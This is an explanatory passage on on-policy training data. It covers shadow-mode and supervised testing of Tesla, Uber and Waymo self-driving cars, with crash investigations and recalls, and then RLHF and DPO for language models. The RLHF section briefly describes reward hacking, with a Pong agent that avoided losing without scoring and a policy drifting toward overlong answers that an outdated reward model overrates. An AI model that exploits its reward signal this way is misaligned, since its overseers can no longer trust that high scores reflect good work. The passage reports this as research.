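In DAgger's terms, beta, the share of decisions that the expert makes, stays at 1 in shadow mode. The software may propose an action at every moment, but the human drives the car. Every recorded situation therefore comes from human driving, and the data are off-policy however many miles the fleet covers. Billions of miles can give a very accurate value for e, the software's error rate in situations that people reach, but no direct measure of its error rate in the situations it would reach by itself. The human keeps driving after each disagreement, so the software's first mistake cannot cause a second.

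Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 25 metres per second behind a slow lorry. Another car is 50 metres back in the lane to its left, travelling at 33 metres per second. The Tesla's driver moves left at once, but the software would have waited two seconds. By then the gap would have shrunk to 34 metres, and the other driver would have had about four seconds to avoid a collision instead of six.

The log records this disagreement, but not how the other driver would have reacted if the Tesla had stayed behind the lorry. In the real drive, she saw the Tesla move early and slowed down behind it. If it had stayed, she might have sped up to get past, and a good policy would then have waited for her, while a bad one would have pulled out in front of her. Replaying her recorded movements would make the late move look safe, because she would slow down for a car that had not yet changed lanes. Engineers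 could simulate her reaction instead, but the result would depend on their model of her.

The log also contains no example of what to do after following the software's proposal. Two seconds after the disagreement, the real Tesla is already in the left lane, so the software never has to choose between braking behind the lorry and squeezing into the smaller gap.

Many disagreements between the system and the driver are also harmless. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that tests against recordings often penalise valid alternatives, such as waiting for another car to pass. An engineer who treats every disagreement as an error will therefore find many that don't matter, and still won't know which small ones would have grown if the system had been driving.

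### How well recordings predict driving

Shadow mode is a form of *open-loop testing*, which compares a policy's proposed actions with what a human driver did. In *closed-loop testing*, the policy's actions determine what happens next, either in a simulator or on a road. The limits of shadow mode would matter little if open-loop scores predicted closed-loop driving well.

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer through a simulated town and compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with how often it reached its destination. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Two networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most trials and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it mistimed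 a turn or went the wrong way. When the researchers added views from two sideways-facing cameras to the test recordings, the correlation rose to 0.77. Recordings are evidently more informative when they include views that a well-driven car does not normally have.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with more towns, harder manoeuvres and more kinds of failure, and found an even weaker relationship. They improved the correlation by over 13% by giving more weight to errors made when the network was uncertain.

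Open-loop tests can predict closed-loop driving better if they are scored differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The distance between the planned path and the human's path had no reliable relationship with closed-loop performance. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, checks whether a car following a four-second plan would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. It ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as a closed-loop simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception was a very cautious system that came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the simulator, which penalised it for driving too slowly.

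A test can rank driving systems in roughly the right order and still give a false idea of how well any of them drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested leading models that score close to human drivers on NAVSIM on ordinary turns in three simulators built from recordings of real streets. Four of the models had planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM, but when they had to drive the turns, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%.

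For one model, the researchers measured the effect of distribution shift directly. When the model was placed at the human driver's recorded positions inside a junction, its planned path strayed too far from the human's in 2% to 3% of frames. This rose to 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving. Rotating a car by only 4 degrees towards that model's weaker side as it entered a junction made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

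Compounding error is only part of the explanation. The models passed 64% of turns on the simulator their developers had used and 36% on the others, so some models may have done worse because the simulator was unfamiliar. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) traces part of the gap to plans that score well but that a car's controls cannot follow accurately.

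Gao and colleagues also tested a remedy that puts nobody at risk. They took an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns and trained 5% of its parameters. Training on recorded drives produced much of the improvement, raising the pass rate to 51%, and DAgger in a simulator raised it to 76%. Leaving out the examples from the model's own states lowered the final pass rate by 9 points in that simulator, and by 14 and 15 points in the two simulators where the model had not trained.

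They then tried the usual substitute for on-policy data, pushing the car off its line and showing it how to return. The model got better at recovering from those pushes, but when it drove by itself, it handled turns no better than a model trained for equally long without the pushes. The pushes apparently did not match the errors that were still causing failures.

### Customers as supervisors

With FSD, the software's own actions determine where the car goes, so the data become on-policy. In the lane-change example, the Tesla actually waits two seconds, and the driver behind it reacts. The customer decides when to take over, much as the expert did in HG-DAgger. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, she can do this by braking, steering, or using a control on the wheel or steering column. She remains responsible for the car at all times. She can switch FSD on at any speed below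 85 miles per hour (38 metres per second).

A takeover is a noisier correction than an expert's label. A customer may take over because the car is about to hit something, or because she is in a hurry, has changed her mind about the route or feels embarrassed in front of the driver behind. Once she takes over, no one can find out whether the software would have recovered. Tesla promises that software updates will continuously improve FSD, but it does not state in its guide to the feature that takeovers become training data. Tesla probably does use them, given Karpathy's description of the data engine, but how it does so can only be inferred.

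Tesla reports that cars with FSD engaged have seven times fewer major and minor collisions. That figure is for the software and a supervising driver together, and the driver may prevent crashes that would reveal the software's faults. Drivers also choose when to turn FSD on, and they may do so more often on easy roads.

The crash data also have gaps. In a 2026 letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Senator Markey's office argued that Tesla receives no data after some crashes, reportedly including several fatal ones. The data may therefore be a "self-selected dataset" that undercounts the most serious incidents.

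*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 crashes in the first nine months of 2026 in which Tesla's driver assistance was involved and airbags deployed. That was more than two and a half times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than mileage, but notes that a growing share of the miles were on city streets, where driving is harder. That shift could explain part of the increase, so the increase does not prove that the software got worse.

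### What US regulators have found

In its most advanced investigation, NHTSA found that FSD could fail to notice when glare or fog had blinded its cameras, and so fail to warn the driver. The investigation began in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of vehicles at 3.2 million. A driver who can take over at any moment may still not know that she needs to, especially if the car has handled the same road well on clear days.

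Tesla developed an update, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. In July 2026, NHTSA was still seeking data from the company through its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.9 million vehicles. According to a Xinhua report carried by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), there were 58 incidents when the investigation opened, including 14 crashes, and 23 people had been injured. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

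NHTSA has also closed a case after Tesla fixed a fault in cars already in use. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that Tesla issued six software updates to help cars detect blocked cameras while moving under remote control. The incidents had been few and minor, so Tesla had time to find and fix the fault before it did much damage.

A driving system's first mistake on a public road may be fatal. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more in federal records. "Engaged" does not mean that the software caused a crash, and Tesla's filings are so heavily redacted that outsiders often cannot tell what the software or the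 driver did.

### Robotaxis without a monitor

Tesla's robotaxis first carried a safety monitor in the front seat. In January 2026 the company began removing the monitors, who were best placed to stop a mistake. Using NHTSA's data, Motorhead counted 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. Two of the crashes with monitors caused injuries, as did at least one without. The count includes crashes of all kinds, so it does not show how many were the software's fault.

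In July 2026 Tesla's AI chief said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Motorhead counted six crashes involving the driverless cars by the end of June, so "notable" must exclude some crashes that Tesla had to report.

Motorhead's own claim that robotaxi crashes are outpacing mileage is also doubtful for the driverless cars. These cars had nine crashes over perhaps half a million miles up to the end of July, then 15 over roughly 1.5 million miles in the next two months. If the two sources count miles in the same way, the crash rate fell, though with so few crashes it could easily change again.

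Remote operators can drive a robotaxi that gets stuck, but they also make mistakes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, found five crashes with an operator in control. Lambert pointed out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but NHTSA's database contains only crashes, so it would not include a takeover that ended safely. Stronger evidence comes from Motorhead, which found no crash with a remote operator in control in over 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, two other robotaxi companies. In four of Tesla's five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself, and the situation was still recoverable until the operator tried to drive out of it.

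On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over as an FSD customer can. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the crashes happened on driverless trips at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour. The two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. In October NHTSA also began considering a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

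### Fleet size and consent

Tesla argues that only a very large fleet encounters enough unusual situations. *How Tesla Is Rolling Out Self-Driving Cars* (Vanian, 2016) quotes Sterling Anderson, then Tesla's Autopilot director, as saying in 2016 that there was "no substitute" for real-world data. He added that a ten-mile demonstration is easy, but capturing every situation in the world is enormously harder. Tesla's cars were already driving more than two million miles a day, enough to encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about twice a day. A hundred test cars each driving 200 miles a day would encounter one about every 50 days.

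The argument is strong for finding rare scenes, but shadow mode can find them while people drive. The argument is weaker for letting the software drive millions of cars. Errors that need on-policy data are often common, such as the failed turns in Gao and colleagues' simulators, and a smaller fleet or a simulator could expose many of them. A large supervised fleet is most useful for errors that are rare and also depend on how real people respond to the software.

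Critics reply that Tesla gets this data from customers who have no professional training and pay for the software instead of being paid to supervise it. These customers choose to switch FSD on, but other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and people in nearby buildings have no say in it. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) describes a crash in Texas in which the car hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving system.

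If FSD prevents as many crashes as Tesla claims, people outside the car also benefit, and the objection about consent is much weaker. Testing that claim would require complete crash records and a comparison of crash rates with FSD on and off for similar drivers, cars, roads and weather. Tesla's sevenfold figure does not establish this, because drivers decide when to use FSD and outsiders cannot check the redacted reports.

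## Road tests by Uber and Waymo

Tesla relies on customers with no special training to supervise its software. Uber and Waymo hired and trained people to sit behind the wheel when they began testing on public roads, which should have been safer. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's software, with a trained operator in the driver's seat, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

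### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Herzberg was crossing from left to right, under streetlights, where there was no crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph.

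| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
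| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software used an object's type and earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever it changed the object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

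The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, steering around her was no longer possible, and the situation had become an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check that the danger was real or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

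When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds were left before impact. Uber had programmed the software to brake hard only if it could avoid the collision completely within the two limits. Because it could not, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Even without the delay, the limits on braking left the software little chance of avoiding the crash. If braking can increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the software had 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 immediately would have reduced the speed at impact to below 20 mph, by a rough calculation, and given Herzberg slightly longer to get clear. But Uber did not let the software brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

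### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever its software was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, tested the standard car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict between its system and Volvo's by moving its radars to another frequency,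 and kept Volvo's system on.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a driver, who monitored the road, and a second operator, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to make the recording quicker. Using one person per car allowed Uber to put more cars on the road. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or told the driver to put her phone away.

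### Why supervision weakens as the system improves

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time.

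The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing at that spot while impaired by drugs. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Before the crash, Uber had forbidden phones and trained its operators for three weeks. It also had cameras pointing at them, but its managers seldom looked at the video. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. When that many trained people break the same rule, the job probably requires more than people can sustain, so one employee's misconduct is probably not the full explanation for the crash.

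Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. The NTSB cites later research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, which found that people who supervise a machine tend to stop checking it properly, a habit known as *automation complacency*. They are worse at detecting failures when the machine seldom fails.

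This affects how much safer a test becomes when the software improves:

accidents per mile = (dangerous errors per mile) × (share of errors the supervisor misses)

Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its alert driver misses 1% of them. The car then has an accident every 10,000 miles. Engineers improve the software until it makes a dangerous error only every 10,000 miles. The driver now goes weeks without having to intervene, and misses half of the errors. The car has an accident every 20,000 miles, so making the software a hundred times better has only halved the accidents. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the most dangerous stage may come when drivers have begun to trust the system but it still needs supervision.

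Uber's software was far from finished, and had handed control back to the operator 19 minutes before the crash. But she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and long uneventful stretches were apparently enough to make her less attentive. HG-DAgger also relies on a human to notice danger, which is easier in a short experiment than on a night shift.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also limited its cars to a one-mile loop and 25 mph, down from 45 mph. These measures address the weakness directly, but they make each mile of practice more expensive and keep the cars from practicing in many situations.

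### Waymo's route to an empty driver's seat

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and ran into the same problem early. In 2013 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, and cameras filmed some of them using phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. The company stopped pursuing a product that would depend on the driver's attention and began working on one that needed no driver.

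Waymo removed the driver in stages. Trained specialists supervised the cars at first, and in 2017 Waymo began running some with nobody in the driver's seat in part of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. It opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020. In San Francisco, employees began riding in driverless cars in 2022, before the public did. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo still enters new cities by running trials on closed courses and then testing in phases on public roads.

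Working in one area at a time limits how many unfamiliar situations the cars meet at once and lets engineers map the roads and learn local habits before the fleet grows. Carrying employees first is useful because they know the car may make mistakes and are likely to report a strange stop or a frightening turn. However, it doesn't make the car any safer for a cyclist in the next lane.

Waymo was late to offer passengers freeway trips, because a mistake at high speed leaves less time to recover and does more damage. Its cars had been driving themselves on freeways for years before the company opened these trips to Californian passengers in November 2025, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By November 2026 it offered them in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

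### California's three permits

When Herzberg died, Arizona had no process for checking a company's safety plans before it tested on public roads. California divides the route to an empty car into three permits, all issued by its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV):

- A permit for testing with a driver requires a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over.
- A driverless testing permit allows an empty seat, but the company must keep a communication link to the car and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with it.
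- A deployment permit allows the company to offer the cars for public use outside a test.

A robotaxi company also needs authorization from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Since a company can hold several permits at once, it can run a public service on city streets while its specialists supervise the same software in places where driving is harder.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed new rules that would open testing to heavy lorries and require companies to report more about failures on the road. The proposal also included narrower penalties, such as limits on where a fleet may drive, for cases where suspending a permit would be excessive. Police who stopped an empty car used to have no driver to ticket, but since July 2026 a separate state law has let them issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

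### What a simulator can supply

Engineers can test unfinished software in a closed-loop simulator, where its mistakes injure nobody, before they test it on a road. They typically start from a recorded scene and put the current software in control of a simulated car. The data are on-policy because the software's own actions affect what happens next. If it brakes late, for example, the car is closer to the pedestrian ahead at the next step. Engineers can then repeat the scene with the pedestrian walking faster or stepping out from behind a lorry.

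After the crash, Uber simulated the Tempe scene with its September 2018 software, and the simulated car did not hit Herzberg. The new version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the road, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left.

Uber could have run tests of this kind before March 2018. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks while the software was driving, so the company had plenty of scenes to base tests on. It used motorised dummies as pedestrians on a closed course, but did so to train the operators. The classification errors did not depend on who was driving, so engineers could have looked for them in recordings of human drives, as Tesla does in shadow mode. Uber already knew about the one-second delay because it had built it into the software. A simulator would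 have shown what happened when that delay was added to late and inconsistent predictions.

Simulators are less reliable at predicting how people react. In Volvo's simulation, Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed whatever the car did. The real Herzberg looked over her shoulder at the car about a second before it hit her, and if it had braked earlier, she might have hurried or stopped. Engineers can add a model of how pedestrians respond, but it is likely to be least accurate in rare and frightening moments because they have few recordings of them.

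Some simulators also give the driving software a clean list of the objects around it instead of raw camera and lidar data. This makes them fast, but such a simulator would have labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from the start, so testing in it would not have revealed the fault that killed her. Software can also become too closely adapted to the simulator it was developed in. Gao and colleagues' driving models passed far more turns in the simulator their developers had used than in unfamiliar simulators.

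### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. On its safety page, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. About 3 crashes caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

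The Waymo figures come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes that were another driver's fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo adjusts them to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that are never reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. The true share may differ between cities, but even without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would be 74% lower. The comparison for serious injuries does not use this correction.

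Waymo's advantage varies with the kind of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A self-driving car can avoid pulling out in front of another vehicle, but it can do less to prevent an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than human drivers, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles.

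This is much stronger evidence than Tesla's sevenfold figure, because no supervising driver was in the car to prevent crashes, although remote staff can help a car in difficulty. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the 271 million miles were therefore driven by versions no longer on the road, and a new version could be worse at something without changing the total much. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so we can't tell from the 82% figure whether Waymo is safer than people on them.

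### Closed lanes and police signals

In May 2026, six months after freeway trips opened to passengers in California, the state restricted Waymo because its cars had driven into construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides across the country. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had driven past signs closing a ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo made changes and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

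On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in the city. On 11 November the DMV declared Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from California's freeways. Waymo again paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else.

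The DMV's order applied to both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its deployment permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, and its driverless cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Because the permissions were separate, the DMV could return freeway driving to the earlier stage, with specialists at the wheel, without stopping the whole service.

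Waymo then issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One addressed vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, and the other addressed vehicles failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still developing a remedy for the first problem but had reportedly already sent out an update for the second, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

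Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so its crash statistics would not include them. But a car in a closed lane may be heading for people working on foot, and counting only injuries would not show that danger until a worker was hit.

The three cars near Burlingame also show how a fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. If one person misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly, but copies of the same software are likely to keep making the same mistake in the same place until the company changes the software or keeps the cars away. Because the cars share software, a good correction also reaches all of them.

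### What earlier stages could have revealed

Road crews often close freeway lanes, so Waymo's specialists must have encountered many closures during the years of supervised driving. But if the car heads for a row of cones, a specialist will normally take over before it gets there, as Tesla's customers do, so nobody learns whether the car would have turned away by itself.

Waymo said that a car with the fault could enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Getting out of a closed lane is a recovery, like steering back from the kerb, so ordinary driving seldom includes it. A company can create the situation without putting an empty car on a public freeway, by starting the car inside a closed lane in a simulator or on a test track with cones and dummy workers.

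Checking that a fault has been fixed takes more work than finding it. Suppose a car wrongly enters one in every 1,000 closures it meets. The chance that it will pass 3,000 closures without a mistake is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so engineers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 need about 3,000 different closures in a row with no failure. A simulator can produce that many quickly, but the tests are useful only if the simulated closures resemble the way road crews really place cones, signs and parked lorries. Whatever tests Waymo ran before its cars returned in July did not prevent more incursions.

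Police signals are harder to practise. When the Highway Patrol holds back traffic, a patrol car slows down and the drivers behind it have to realise that they must not pass. This is rarer than a lane closure, and what happens depends on how the officer and the other drivers react to the robotaxi. A replay of a human drive would be of limited use, because the human stayed behind the patrol car. The hand-signal fault, in which a car stops correctly but sets off again too soon, also shows up only when the car controls its own brakes. Waymo could stage both situations on a closed course with real officers, once it knew that they were a problem.

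Driving on public roads is probably still the surest way to find situations that nobody thought to stage. That is a reasonable defence of the first incursions in May, but a weaker one of those in November, when Waymo had known about the problem for six months and could have staged it with cones on a test track.

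## Preference training on a language model's own outputs

Unlike a robotaxi, a language model can practise without putting strangers at risk, because only the people or programs that judge its practice answers need to see them. Its developers mainly have to decide whether on-policy data are worth the extra computing and human labour.

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A person says which of two attempts by the learner is better, instead of supplying the correct action as DAgger's expert does. This suits tasks where people can recognise good work more easily than demonstrate it.

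### From Pong to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept seeing clips of the policy's latest behaviour.

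The reward model gives each clip a total reward, R, and turns the totals for clips A and B into a prediction:

chance that a person prefers A = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If A's total is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and chess ratings work in much the same way. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

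Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up extremely long rallies. A program with access to the true score made the comparisons in this test, so human error cannot explain the failure. The researchers attribute it to the policy reaching new situations while the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so its clips probably taught the reward model much more about losing than about winning. This is another case of distribution shift, this time affecting the reward model.

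The same approach works for a language model, which writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the prompt and the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the whole answer as the rollout. RLHF then has five steps:

1. The model, which has usually already trained on examples of good answers, writes two or more answers to each prompt.
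2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. A reward model learns to score the chosen answers higher.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.
5. People compare answers from the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

In step 4, the language model is trained to maximise

average reward − b × (distance from the starting model)

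The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have changed. The number b, usually called beta, sets how strongly the training discourages change. It is unrelated to DAgger's beta.

Step 5 is optional and takes more human time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected new comparisons of outputs from newer models in 2022, and Meta did the same for Llama 2 in 2023.

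### Why an old reward model misjudges new answers

Suppose the first answers are between 50 and 300 words long, and people usually prefer the longer of two because short answers leave things out. The reward model may learn to reward length itself. Training then pushes the language model toward 1,000-word answers, which score even higher. Nobody has compared answers of that length, so the reward model's training data doesn't show that readers find them tedious.

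Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, measured this kind of decline using a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained a smaller preference model on the larger model's choices. As the policy moved away from the answers in the training data, the smaller model's choices matched the larger model's less often. The larger model's ratings of the policy first rose and then fell, although the policy was still being trained to score well on the smaller model.

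New comparisons address the problem directly. A theoretical analysis in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds that collecting preference data closer to the current policy's outputs can reduce the reward model's mismatch. Other methods try to keep the reward model current without new human judgements. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds it the policy's changing internal states, and the one in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates it at each training step using the policy's latest answers. These methods are cheaper, but the reward model still has no direct evidence of whether people would dislike the 1,000-word answers.

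*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested several schedules for collecting preference comparisons, using a language model with 9 billion parameters. One version collected every comparison on the starting model's answers before training the policy. A second retrained the reward model and the policy after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both after every 64. The second and third did much better than the first with the same number of comparisons.

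Asghari and colleagues' best version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the first version achieved with 200,000. Fresh answers were only part of the reason, because the best version also generated 16 answers to each prompt and selected for comparison the pair on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. A reward model built on a larger language model stood in for people, so the reduction with real people could be different. They also predict a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation.

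### Training without writing anything

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers. It relies on a mathematical fact about the goal in step 4. For any reward r, the best policy gives each answer the probability

policy(answer) = start(answer) × exp(r(answer)/b) / Z

Here start(answer) is the starting model's probability for the answer, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Rearranging gives

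r(answer) = b × log(policy(answer)/start(answer)) + b × log Z

Z is impractical to calculate because it involves every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out:

r(A) − r(B) = b × log(policy(A)/start(A)) − b × log(policy(B)/start(B))

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose b is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer 150 times likelier than at the start and the rejected answer 150 times less likely. The logarithms of these two ratios are about 5 and −5, so the rewards differ by 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 73%.

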